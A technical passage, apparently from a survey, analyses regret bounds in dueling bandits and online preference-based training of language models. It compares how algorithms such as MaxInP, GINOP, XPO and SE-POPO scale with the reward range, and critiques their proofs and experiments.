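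Yue and colleagues (2012) measured regret in win probabilities instead of rewards. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) shows that the two measures agree up to constant factors when rewards lie between 0 and 1. When the largest gap between rewards is 10, regret in rewards can be up to 20 times regret in win probabilities. The choice of measure can therefore change regret by a factor roughly proportional to R, but not by one exponential in R.

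### The worst slope in the early bounds

Saha and Gopalan assume that rewards are weighted sums of $d$ features. Their algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), starts with some random comparisons and fits the weights by maximum likelihood. It keeps every option that could still be the best, given the uncertainty in the fit, and compares the two whose difference in reward is most uncertain. It then refits the weights and repeats.

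The uncertainty about the gap between $x$ and $y$ is $\eta\,\lVert x-y\rVert_{V^{-1}}$. The matrix $V$ is the sum of $z_i z_i^\top$ over past comparisons, with $z_i$ the difference between the two feature vectors, and

$$\eta = \frac{\kappa}{2}\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{2T}{d}\Big) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

The factor κ comes from the sigmoid's smallest slope, as in Zhu and colleagues' bound for a fixed dataset. An option the algorithm keeps can be worse than the best by at most $2\eta$ times the norm for the compared pair. Over $T$ rounds, those norms add up to about $\sqrt{dT}$. Since η is about $\kappa\sqrt d$, the total regret is on the order of $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$.

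The abstract gives the rate as $d\sqrt T$, which leaves out the factor κ. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) also leaves κ out of its bound for CoLSTIM, an algorithm that chooses the option that looks best and then a strong challenger for it. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) lists the regret of both approaches as $\kappa d\sqrt T$.

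κ also affects how MaxInP behaves, because η depends on κ and determines when the algorithm drops an option. Suppose there are only two options, whose rewards differ by 10. An option at least as good as its rival would lose 20 comparisons in a row less than one time in a million, so 20 straight losses are enough reason to drop it. But with κ at 22,000 and δ at 1 per cent, MaxInP keeps the weaker option for about 16 million comparisons, each of which adds 5 points of regret.

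Recent algorithms still use the worst slope. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts MaxInP for a service that must not show users too many poor pairs. Over the rounds so far, the total reward of the better option in each pair must be nearly as high as a trusted baseline's. If the algorithm can't guarantee this with the pair it would otherwise choose, it shows the baseline with an informative partner. The main term of the regret is again $\kappa d\sqrt T$. The safety requirement adds a term containing $\kappa^2 d^2$, which doesn't grow with the number of rounds but grows like $e^{2R}$ with the size of the rewards.

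### How logistic bandits use the local slope

In a logistic bandit, the learner picks one option at a time and receives a payoff of 1 with probability $\sigma(h(x))$ and 0 otherwise. The payoff might be a click on an advertisement, with $h(x)$ the log-odds of a click. Regret is then the expected number of clicks lost. Filippi and colleagues analysed this problem in 2010 using the worst slope. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (Bae and Lee, 2026) describes how Faury and colleagues (2020) and Abeille and colleagues (2021) reduced the role of κ. In the table, κ* is the inverse of the slope at the best option.

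| Analysis | Regret, ignoring logarithms | Factor on $d\sqrt T$ if κ and κ* are 22,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Filippi and colleagues | $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ | 22,000 |
| Faury and colleagues | $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ | 148 |
| Abeille and colleagues | $d\sqrt{T/\kappa^*}$ | 0.007 |

The improvement comes from weighting each past choice by the slope at that choice. The matrix $V$ counts all choices equally, while

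$$H = \sum_{i} \sigma'\big(h(x_i)\big)\,x_i x_i^\top$$

counts a saturated choice for very little. This is the matrix of Fisher information from the fixed-dataset case, without the division by $n$. As in that case, the error measured with $H$ does not depend on the size of the rewards (here it is about $\sqrt d$), and converting from $H$ to $V$ costs a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. Faury and colleagues still pay this factor once. Abeille and colleagues avoid it in the main term.

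The last row of the table follows from a short calculation. Let $s_t$ be the slope at the option chosen in round $t$. The error in that option's log-odds is at most about $\sqrt d\,\lVert x_t\rVert_{H^{-1}}$, and multiplying by $s_t$ gives the error in its click probability. The sum of $s_t\lVert x_t\rVert^2_{H^{-1}}$ over all rounds is about $d$, up to a logarithm. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

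$$\sum_t s_t\,\sqrt d\,\lVert x_t\rVert_{H^{-1}} \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\sum_t s_t}\;\sqrt{\sum_t s_t\lVert x_t\rVert^2_{H^{-1}}} \;\approx\; d\sqrt{\sum_t s_t}.$$

As the learner settles on the best option, $s_t$ approaches $1/\kappa^*$, and the total approaches $d\sqrt{T/\kappa^*}$.

Saturation reduces regret here because the payoff is itself a sigmoid. If even the best advertisement gets one click in 22,000 views, choosing a worse one loses almost no clicks. The dueling bandit measures regret in the rewards inside the sigmoid, so this benefit disappears. Without the factor $s_t$ in front, the same calculation gives

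$$\sum_t \sqrt d\,\lVert z_t\rVert_{H^{-1}} \;\lesssim\; d\sqrt{\sum_t \frac{1}{s_t}},$$

where $z_t$ is the difference between the two options and $s_t$ is now the slope at the gap between them. A good learner ends up comparing options that are both close to the best. Their gap is near zero and $1/s_t$ is near 4, so the main term is about $2d\sqrt T$.

Comparisons have an advantage over yes-or-no ratings of single answers. With such ratings, if raters rejected the best answer only once in 22,000 times, regret in log-odds would be about $d\sqrt{\kappa^* T}$, or $148\,d\sqrt T$. Comparing two excellent answers avoids the factor of 148, because raters often disagree about which is better.

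### Choosing both options together

Ben Yahmed and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm, GINOP, for general classes of reward functions. They limit every reward to between $-S$ and $S$, so that $R = 2S$, and assume that the class contains the true reward function. In each round, the algorithm fits a reward function $\hat r$ by maximum likelihood. It then forms a confidence set of all reward functions whose total logistic loss on past comparisons is within a fixed margin of the lowest possible. The margin is

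$$\beta_t = \tfrac52 + 60(R+1)\,\log\frac{N\,(e+\log(1+t))}{\delta},$$

where $N$ measures the size of the class. It grows in proportion to R, with no factor of κ. Because the set is based on the loss, it also keeps the lower limit that unanimous labels place on a gap, whereas MaxInP's symmetric margin does not.

The algorithm next works out $\omega(x,x')$, the largest disagreement about the gap between $x$ and $x'$ among reward functions in the set. It compares the pair with the highest value of

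$$\hat r(x) + \hat r(x') + \omega(x,x').$$

Suppose that options A, B and C have estimated rewards of 5, 4.5 and 0. Across the set, the gap between A and B varies by 1 point, and the gap between A and C varies by 4 points. Comparing A with B scores 5 + 4.5 + 1 = 10.5, and comparing A with C scores 5 + 0 + 4 = 9. Comparing A with itself scores 5 + 5 + 0 = 10, since there is no uncertainty about a gap of zero. The algorithm therefore compares A with B. Once the uncertainty about that gap falls below 0.5, it shows A twice instead. It would compare A with C only if the uncertainty about their gap were more than 5 points, in which case C could be better than A.

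This rule limits the regret of every round to $\omega(x_t,x_t')$. The chosen pair scores at least as high as the pair in which the best option replaces $x_t$, which gives

$$\hat r(x^*) - \hat r(x_t) \;\le\; \omega(x_t,x_t') - \omega(x^*,x_t').$$

The same holds when the best option replaces $x_t'$. While the true reward function is in the set, each true gap to the best option exceeds its estimate by at most the corresponding ω. Adding the inequalities cancels every term that involves $x^*$ and leaves twice the regret on one side and $2\,\omega(x_t,x_t')$ on the other. The learner can be very uncertain about bad options without adding to its regret, as long as it does not choose them.

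### Counting surprises

The remaining step is to show that ω cannot stay large for many rounds. For linear rewards, the matrix calculation shows this. For other reward functions, Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in 2013. A new query is independent of earlier ones, at a scale ε, if some function in the class fits all the earlier queries within ε but is off by more than ε on the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every query is independent of those before it. If the dimension is low, a learner soon stops encountering queries whose rewards it can't predict from earlier ones.

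With saturated choices, a function can fit many earlier observations well and still have the wrong reward gaps. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that the dimension then grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if it covers errors of every size. They study bandits with one option per round, with log-odds between $-S$ and $S$. For the sigmoid, the dimension is at least

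$$\frac{d-1}{4b}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{b}{4300}\Big), \qquad b = \min\{\lfloor S\rfloor,\, d-1\}.$$

They conclude that any analysis based on this global dimension includes a factor that scales with κ, but the formula supports a weaker claim. With 100 features and $S = 10$, κ is in the tens of thousands, while the lower bound on the dimension is only 2.5. Their general theorem gives a faster rate for large $S$, which approaches $e^{S/40}$ with enough features, but this is still only about the fortieth root of κ. The result shows that the global dimension must eventually grow exponentially, but not that it is large for realistic rewards.

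Bakhtiari and colleagues' own solution is to count only surprises below a certain size, which leaves a factor of $e^S$ in a lower-order term. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the original version of this argument required the fitted model to be accurate on every option but bounded its errors only on the options already chosen. The number of rounds with a bad model could therefore grow in proportion to $T$. In the corrected version, Bakhtiari and colleagues thank Abeille for finding a serious error, and they limit the size of the errors instead of the set of models.

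GINOP's analysis builds the slope into the definition. A new pair $z$ is independent of earlier pairs $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ if some reward function has an expected excess logistic loss of at most $\varepsilon^2$ on them in total, but

$$\sigma'(\Delta_z)\,\big(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z\big)^2 > \varepsilon^2,$$

where $\Delta_z$ is the true gap of the new pair and $\hat\Delta_z$ is that function's gap. At a true gap of 10, the error has to be about 74 times as large as at a gap of zero to count as a surprise. Ben Yahmed and colleagues call the result the locally sensitive eluder dimension. For linear rewards it is about $d$, up to a logarithm and a factor proportional to R. Only the proof uses it, so the algorithm never has to compute it.

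### The regret bound and the early phase

This dimension bounds the sum of $\sqrt{s_t}\,\omega_t$, where $s_t$ is the slope at the compared gap, but regret depends on the sum of $\omega_t$ itself. The two are close when the compared options are close. Neither option is better than the best one, so the gap between them is at most twice the regret of the round. A round with little regret therefore has a slope near 1/4 and an informative label. Rounds with large gaps can have uninformative labels, and here the proof falls back on the smallest slope. For linear rewards, the result is

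$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\lesssim\; 2d\sqrt{T} + \kappa\,d^3,$$

ignoring logarithms and constants. For general reward functions the second term is $\kappa\,\Gamma_T$, where $\Gamma_T$ depends on the size of the class and the square of its dimension.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences can be as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. For the main term this is right. A comparison of two equally good options carries as much information about their gap as a direct measurement with a standard error of 2, and no algorithm can do better than order $d\sqrt T$, according to a lower bound from Li and colleagues that the paper cites. But the claim applies only after the term $\kappa d^3$ has stopped dominating. The two terms are equal when $T = \kappa^2 d^4/4$:

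| Largest gap R | κ | Rounds with 1 feature | Rounds with 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 23 | 230,000 |
| 5 | 150 | 5,700 | 57 million |
| 10 | 22,028 | 120 million | 1.2 trillion |

With ten features and a largest gap of 10, the bound is not useful for the first 2.2 million rounds, because until then $\kappa d^3$ is larger than the most a learner could lose in total at 10 points per round. These figures are rough because the omitted constants are large. The algorithm's actual regret may also be far below the bound.

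The exponential early phase is avoidable for at least some problems. Suppose there are ten unrelated options, one with a reward of 10 and the rest with a reward of 0. A simple learner could compare each of the 45 pairs 20 times. The best option would almost certainly win all 180 of its comparisons, and the learner could then show only that option without ever measuring the gap of 10. It would lose 8,100 points over the 900 rounds, while $\kappa d^3$ is 22 million.

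With any fixed set of unrelated options, a learner can avoid an exponential factor by repeatedly comparing all the remaining options and dropping those that clearly lose. This works because poor options are dropped quickly and comparisons between close contenders give informative labels. It is less clear whether a learner can always avoid the factor when options share features and there are too many to compare directly. The lower bound that Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite concerns the main term, so it does not settle whether the factor of κ in the early phase is necessary.

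### What the experiments test

Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran GINOP for 2,000 rounds on sets of 30 options and averaged the results over 20 trials. With linear rewards and 10, 15 or 20 features, GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and a method that randomly samples plausible rewards. They attribute this to the other methods' dependence on κ.

The linear experiment is a weak test of that explanation because its gaps are small. The weights have length at most 2 and each option has length 1, so gaps could reach 4, but 30 random options with 10 features typically have a largest gap of about 2.6 or less. A gap of 2.6 gives a κ of about 15. The experiment also sets one of CoLSTIM's parameters to the number of features times the number of options, as its developers advise. If this parameter is the length of CoLSTIM's initial exploration, that exploration takes up 300 of the 2,000 rounds with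 10 features and 600 with 20.

Another experiment probably had much larger gaps. Its reward is the Ackley function, a bumpy curve often used to test optimisation methods, on a line of 30 evenly spaced points. Unless the researchers rescaled it, the rewards differ by up to 12.5 points and κ is about 260,000. GINOP did clearly better than two earlier methods within 2,000 rounds, which suggests that its early phase is much shorter than the bound. MR-LPF, a method from Kayal and colleagues that works in phases and had already removed κ from the main term, did about as well. Many of the points also have intermediate rewards, so a learner can find close comparisons. In a third experiment, GINOP beat two methods that use neural networks, but no gap exceeded 2.

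None of the experiments increases R alone, so they don't show how regret grows with the size of the rewards. They probably also use a smaller margin than the theorem requires. For the linear experiment, the formula for $\beta_t$ gives at least 4,500. A reward function that treats all options as equal has a total loss of only 1,386 after 2,000 comparisons, so it would still be in the confidence set at the end, and the algorithm would have had little basis for ruling out any option. The paper gives the uncertainty for linear rewards only up to a constant of proportionality, so the value used in practice could be much smaller.

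GINOP is also hard to use with large models because it has to consider every pair of options and, for each pair, every reward function in the confidence set. This is manageable for 30 options with linear rewards, but Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave an efficient version for general reward functions to future work. A language model has far too many possible answers for such a search, so methods such as SE-POPO use the model's own answers, as they improve, to find close comparisons.

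## Online training of language models against an improving opponent

In online training of a language model, the current policy writes one answer to each prompt and a sampler writes another. A rater picks the better answer, and the developer updates the policy. The sampler is in effect the policy's opponent, and the choice of sampler largely determines whether the number of labels has to grow exponentially with R.

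### XPO and its fixed opponent

In ordinary online DPO, the current policy writes both answers. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail even when there are only two possible answers. If the reference policy almost never gives the better one, training may run for up to $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds without trying it, and the policy stays at least an eighth of a point short of optimal the whole time. That is about 260 rounds when β is 0.02 and 134,000 when β is 0.01. Saturation doesn't cause this failure, which would also occur with exact reward scores.

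Their algorithm, XPO, adds a bonus to the DPO loss so that the policy tries new answers. After $t$ rounds it picks the policy that minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)}\right),$$

where $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ are the winner and loser in round $i$, and $\tilde y_i$ is whichever of them the sampler wrote. The second sum is the usual DPO loss. The first is the bonus, which lowers the probability of the sampler's answers and so leaves more for others.

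This is a form of optimism, a standard exploration rule that treats untested options as if they were as good as the data allow. If they are that good, the policy improves, and if not, the new labels correct the estimate. The bonus is connected to optimism through the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem. For the best policy under a reward $r$, the scaled log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of an answer equals its reward minus $V(x)$, the highest penalised reward that any policy can reach on the prompt $x$. A policy that gives the sampler's answers a low probability therefore acts as if much better answers exist.

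XPO always uses the reference policy as its sampler. Xie and colleagues report that drawing both answers from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when β is small. Their proof also works for any other fixed sampler and for one that picks at random among the past policies.

If an answer's total reward lies between 0 and R, the best policy that XPO finds in $T$ rounds loses at most about

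$$(V_{\max}+R)\;e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2 T}{T}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and $V_{\max}$ limits the size of their scaled log-ratios. The coverability constant $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how hard it is to cover all of these policies with one source of data. It is the smallest number C for which some distribution gives every answer at least 1/C of the probability that any of the policies gives it. With two possible answers it is at most 2, however rarely the reference policy gives the better one, so XPO avoids the factor of $e^{1/(8\beta)}$.

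The number of rounds $T$ needed to bring the bound on the loss below ε grows like $(V_{\max}+R)^2e^{4R}/\varepsilon^2$. When the largest gap $R$ is 5, $e^{4R}$ is about 485 million. Xie and colleagues leave this factor out when they summarise the result as $C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

Part of the exponent is probably an artifact of the proof. The proof sketch uses the sigmoid only to convert logistic loss into squared error in the rewards. Converting an error in win probability into an error in the reward gap multiplies it by about κ, or $e^R$, so a tighter conversion should make the number of labels grow as $e^{2R}$. Accounting for how little labels vary at large gaps might halve the exponent again, as it does for a fixed dataset.

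The rest is a real limit on methods with a fixed opponent. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 0, R−2 and R. The reference policy nearly always gives the worst answer, and gives each of the others once in $M$ times. Both good answers beat the bad one almost every time, so comparisons with it hardly help to tell them apart. A direct comparison would favour the best answer 88 per cent of the time, but it can only happen when the reference policy produces a good answer, about once in $M/2$ rounds. With probability at least 1/64, the policy being trained keeps losing at least 0.01 points until round $M$ or round $e^R/2$, whichever comes first. If $R$ is 10 and $M$ is large, that is about 11,000 rounds. The loss and its probability are small, but the growth with $e^R$ does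 not come from a loose step in a proof. This growth is far below the $e^{4R}$ in XPO's bound, and the true worst case is somewhere between them.

### Did anyone conjecture that the exponential was unavoidable?

Chen and colleagues present their algorithm SE-POPO, which avoids a fixed opponent, as the answer to an open problem. They write that Xie and colleagues raised the problem and conjectured that the exponential might be unavoidable. The abstract of the later conference version, *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, repeats the claim about the open problem.

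A footnote in the May 2024 version of the XPO paper calls exponential dependence on the reward range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and adds that all earlier guarantees have it. This is stronger than a conjecture, but the paper doesn't prove it. The paper's discussion of future work mentions bounds adapted to individual problems, environments with random transitions and other kinds of feedback, but not the size of the rewards. The footnote is right about measuring a large reward gap from direct comparisons, but a learner can find a good policy without measuring one.

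### SE-POPO's two changes

Chen and colleagues attribute the exponential growth in error to converting win probabilities into rewards, which divides any error in the probability by the sigmoid's slope at the gap in reward between an answer and the opponent's answer. If the opponent's answer is 1 point worse, an error of 0.001 in the win probability becomes an error of 0.005 points in the reward. If it is 10 points worse, the same error becomes 22 points, which is more than the range of rewards.

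Their first change is to base the bonus on win probability instead of reward. With the sampler $\pi_{\text{sam}}$ held fixed, a subroutine called POPO chooses the policy that maximises the log-likelihood of the labels plus

$$\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{sam}}}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

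The bonus is the win rate that the policy would have against the sampler if the policy's implied rewards were correct. A win rate can't exceed 1, so an untested answer that might be 20 points better than the sampler's gets almost the same bonus as one that might be 10 points better. If the bonus were measured on the reward scale, the first answer's would be about twice as large as the second's.

POPO's guarantee also concerns win rates. Over $T$ rounds, the policies' total shortfall against the best policy, measured by how often each beats the sampler, is at most on the order of

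$$\sqrt{d\,T\,\log\frac{T}{d}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}}\;+\;\beta\,T\,C_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of reward functions under consideration, $d$ is the number of features that describe win probabilities, and $C_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. R does not appear in the bound, because large gaps don't make win probabilities harder to estimate. (The theorem prints the bonus weight α upside down. With the printed value, one term in the proof grows like $T^{3/2}$, but the inverse gives the stated rate.)

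Their Lemma 4.1 converts win rates back into rewards. Let $y^*$ be the best answer to a prompt and $R$ at least 1. If $y$ is at most 1 point better than the opponent's answer $y'$, then

$$r(x,y^*)-r(x,y)\;\le\;20\,R\,\Big[P(y^*\text{ beats }y')-P(y\text{ beats }y')\Big].$$

The proof has three cases. Since $y$ is at most 1 point better than $y'$, it wins at most 75 per cent of the time.

- If $y^*$ wins more than 80 per cent of the time, the win rates differ by at least 0.05. The right-hand side is then at least $R$, which no reward gap exceeds.
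- If $y$ wins less than 45 per cent of the time, the win rates again differ by at least 0.05, because $y^*$ wins at least half the time.
- Otherwise, both answers are between 0.5 points worse and 1.5 points better than $y'$. The slope of the sigmoid is at least 0.149 there, so the reward gap is at most 6.7 times the difference in win rates.

The lemma fails without the condition on $y$. If $y'$, $y$ and $y^*$ have rewards of 0, 8 and 10, the win rates of $y$ and $y^*$ against $y'$ differ by 0.00029, and the reward gap of 2 is about 6,900 times larger. With $R = 10$, the lemma would limit this factor to 200.

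### How the opponent improves

At the start, the only available sampler is the reference policy, which may be R points worse than the best policy. Chen and colleagues' second change is to run POPO about R times, using each run's output as the sampler for the next.

For example, suppose that the reference policy's answers are all 10 points worse than the best ones, and that each run of POPO produces a policy whose win rate against the sampler is 5 percentage points below the best possible. The best policy would beat the reference policy 99.995 per cent of the time, so the first run's policy beats it about 95 per cent of the time. That makes the new policy 2.9 points better than the reference policy and 7.1 points worse than the best. With this policy as the sampler, the next run reduces the shortfall to 4.1 points, and two more runs reduce it to 1.5 and then 0.3. If the reference policy remained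 the sampler, reducing the shortfall to 1.5 points would require a win rate within 0.016 percentage points of the best possible, rather than within 5.

The runs form a chain of close comparisons, like the chain between answers A and E, but the learner has to create each link before it can use it. Chen and colleagues' proof relies on an improvement of only 1 point per run, so it needs about R runs.

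The resulting bound is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,R^{7}\,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

labels to find a policy that loses at most ε, where the tilde hides logarithms. The seventh power comes from several places in the proof:

1. Lemma 4.1 multiplies the error in the win rate by R.
2. In each run, some prompts may fail to improve. Their share adds up over about R runs, which makes the error proportional to $R^2$.
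3. A prompt left behind can cost up to R points, so the error in the final reward is proportional to $R^3\sqrt{d/T}$.
4. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes $dR^6/\varepsilon^2$ labels per run, and there are about R runs.

The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$. With a million labels per run, β would have to be well below 0.001. The penalty then has almost no influence on the target, so the theorem applies to finding the answers with the highest reward rather than the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference policy.

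### How the bound compares at realistic gaps

A seventh power grows quickly too. The table leaves out all constants and every other factor in the bounds.

| Largest gap R | $R^7$ (SE-POPO) | $e^{R}$ | $e^{2R}$ | $e^{4R}$ (XPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 7.4 | 55 | 2,980 |
| 5 | 78,000 | 148 | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 10 | 10 million | 22,000 | 485 million | $2\times10^{17}$ |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 485 million | $2\times10^{17}$ | $6\times10^{34}$ |
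| 25 | 6.1 billion | 72 billion | $5\times10^{21}$ | $3\times10^{43}$ |

SE-POPO's factor is smaller than the one proved for XPO at every value of R. If a tighter proof reduced XPO's factor to $e^{2R}$, SE-POPO's would be larger for R between about 1.6 and 6.6. SE-POPO's $R^7$ is also larger than $e^R$, the smallest possible worst-case factor with a fixed opponent, until R reaches about 21.5. A gap of 21.5 means the weaker answer wins about once in two billion comparisons, and no human rater is that consistent. The factor of 20 in Lemma 4.1 also multiplies SE-POPO's number of labels by 400.

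The result is therefore useful mainly because it shows that the exponential growth can be avoided. The bound isn't a useful estimate of how many labels to buy, and the power of seven is probably much too high, since a chain of known answers needs only on the order of $R^2$ labels.

An algorithm with an exponential in a minor term of its bound can also need fewer comparisons than one with a high power in the main term. GINOP, the dueling-bandit algorithm with an early phase of $\kappa d^3$, needs about $4d^2/\varepsilon^2 + \kappa d^3/\varepsilon$ comparisons to reach an average loss of ε per round. With ten features, R at 10 and ε at 0.1, this is about 220 million. SE-POPO needs 10 billion, before logarithmic factors. The comparison is rough because the two results count different kinds of features.

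### What the number of features can hide

Chen and colleagues assume that every win probability is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features of the prompt and the two answers. This assumption is unusual with the Bradley-Terry model. Most of the theory instead assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features, which makes win probabilities sigmoids of such sums. Writing those probabilities as weighted sums may require far more features.

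When one prompt has a small number of unrelated answers, each answer can have its own feature, which records its average win rate against the current sampler. These features are enough for the proof, so $d$ is the number of answers and does not depend on R.

When answers share features, though, $d$ can itself grow exponentially with the size of the reward. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this, but an example shows that it follows from their assumption. With fewer than 600 reward features, 8,103 answers can have feature vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. For each answer, some choice of weights makes it 9 points better than the sampler's answer and every other answer at least 9 points worse than the sampler's. The largest gap is 30. The win probabilities against the sampler can be written in a table with a row for each choice of weights and a column for each answer. The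 entries on the diagonal are almost 1 and the others almost 0, so the table has full rank, and at least 8,103 features are needed to write its entries as weighted sums.

In general, this construction uses around $19R$ reward features and forces $d$ to be at least about $e^{0.3R}$. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replace $d$ with a more general measure of complexity, related to the eluder dimension, but in this example that measure must be about as large as $d$. Bakhtiari and colleagues' exponential lower bound for the eluder dimension is consistent with this.

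The example is a problem for the method as well as for the assumption. Every answer but one loses to the sampler at least 8,103 times out of 8,104, so the labels contain almost no information until the policy tries the best answer by chance. A learner that compared the weak answers with each other would do better, because their rewards typically differ by about a point, and those differences indicate which weights are right.

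The construction is uninformative at moderate gaps. When R is 10, it only shows that $d$ is at least 20, which is less than the number of reward features the construction uses. It therefore shows that SE-POPO's bound is not polynomial in R for every problem with linear rewards, but not that SE-POPO is inefficient on realistic problems.

### Experiments with Llama-3-8B

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations with each of three methods: iterative DPO, XPO and SE-POPO. A reward model chose the winner of each comparison in place of human raters. The table gives the results after the third iteration. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge answers against a baseline, and the length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Rewards are in the reward model's own units.

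| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Win rate on held-out prompts | Average reward on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 36.10 | 8.28 | 72.37% | −2.33 |
| XPO | 38.23 | 8.21 | 73.01% | −2.09 |
| SE-POPO | 40.12 | 8.39 | 73.33% | −2.03 |

SE-POPO comes first in every column, but the margins over XPO are small. Xie and colleagues, who ran experiments with a similar setup, warn that changing only the random seed can shift win rates on chat benchmarks by 3 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues also chose the bonus weights for XPO and SE-POPO by their performance on AlpacaEval, which gives both an advantage over DPO there. On nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO scored highest on four, XPO on three and DPO on two.

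The experiments do not test the theory's main idea, which is to train a policy to beat a sampler that is held fixed. All three methods draw both answers from the latest policy, which also becomes the new reference policy after each iteration. The methods differ only in the bonus, which is zero in the third iteration.

Even the bonuses are more alike than the theory suggests. Computing SE-POPO's full bonus requires new answers from the policy during each update, which was too slow. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the part that concerns the policy's own answers and keep

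$$\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y'$ is the sampler's answer. They prove that this makes little difference when β is small. Like XPO's bonus, it lowers the probability of answers that the sampler has already given. With β at 0.1, the sigmoid is nearly straight until the log-ratio approaches 10 in size, and over that range SE-POPO's bonus is simply XPO's with a different weight. From the weights in the first iteration, it was about 2.5 times as strong. Some of the difference in scores may come from that. Both bonuses also tend to make answers longer, and SE-POPO's were about 4 per cent longer than DPO's.

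In a separate, more relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the opponent in iterative DPO. Both answers came from the current policy in the first version, while in the second, one came from the current policy and one from the original model. After the third iteration, the first version beat the original model 91.24 per cent of the time and the second 89.44 per cent. They report average rewards of −2.63 for the first version and −0.02 for the second, but these appear to be swapped. The main results give −0.02 for iterative DPO on the same kind of test, and they write that the version with the original model as opponent failed to improve further.

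With the numbers in the correct order, the average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 between the second and third iterations when the opponent was the current policy, and from −4.09 to −2.63 when it was the original model. The choice of opponent seems to have mattered more than the exploration bonus, because the final difference is 2.6 points, while adding either bonus to DPO raised the reward by only 0.6 points on these prompts. But the two versions' win rates against the original model differ by less than 2 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at those win rates would have missed most of the improvement.

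### Comparing each policy with the one before

However, drawing both answers from the current policy doesn't always work. Li and Yan give an example in which it fails for VPO, an earlier algorithm that draws answers this way and adds an optimistic bonus, measured relative to a fixed calibration policy. In the example, one answer has a reward of 1, two others have a reward of 0, and the calibration policy mostly gives the good answer. If the first round doesn't include the good answer, the two bad ones could still be far better than it, given the data so far. The bonus therefore favours the bad answers. The policy then produces pairs of bad answers, and comparing them doesn't reveal how either compares with the good one.

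VPO has at least a 16 per cent chance of losing half a point or more in every round from the second until about round $\tfrac12 e^{R/\beta}$, where R is the largest reward that the algorithm allows for. The true reward gap is only 1. The loss occurs because the gaps that the bonus treats as uncertain don't match the pairs that raters see.

Li and Yan's algorithm removes the mismatch. In each round, it compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, then updates the reward estimate with a bonus measured relative to the current policy. The current policy becomes the opponent in the next round, so the opponent improves after every label instead of only after a complete run, as in SE-POPO.

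They analyse a single prompt with $A$ unrelated answers and rewards between 0 and R. Without a KL penalty, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most on the order of

$$\big(A^{3/2}R^{3/2}+A^2R\big)\sqrt T,$$

ignoring logarithms. The number of labels needed for an average loss of ε therefore grows like $R^3$, far more slowly than SE-POPO's $R^7$. It also grows with the fourth power of the number of answers, which rules out any direct application to a language model, where the possible answers are practically unlimited. SE-POPO's bound can cover many prompts and answers if they share features, subject to the doubts about $d$.

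The KL penalty brings back some of the exponential dependence on reward size. For each pair of answers, Li and Yan's bound contains the smaller of two terms. One is proportional to $e^{\Delta}$, where Δ is the gap in reward between the two answers. The other has no exponential in the gap, but it grows with $T$ and with how strongly the reference policy favours the worse answer. This fits the earlier calculation for two answers, where errors in a large gap mattered much only if the reference policy rarely gave the better answer.

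Li and Yan obtain regret of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ by always using the second term. When β is 0.02, the exponent is 0.505, close to the usual 1/2. When β is 1, the exponent is 2/3, and the number of labels grows like $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The bound is polynomial in every other parameter, and they describe it as the first such regret bound for online RLHF. Chen and colleagues' earlier result concerns the quality of the final policy, not the reward lost during training.

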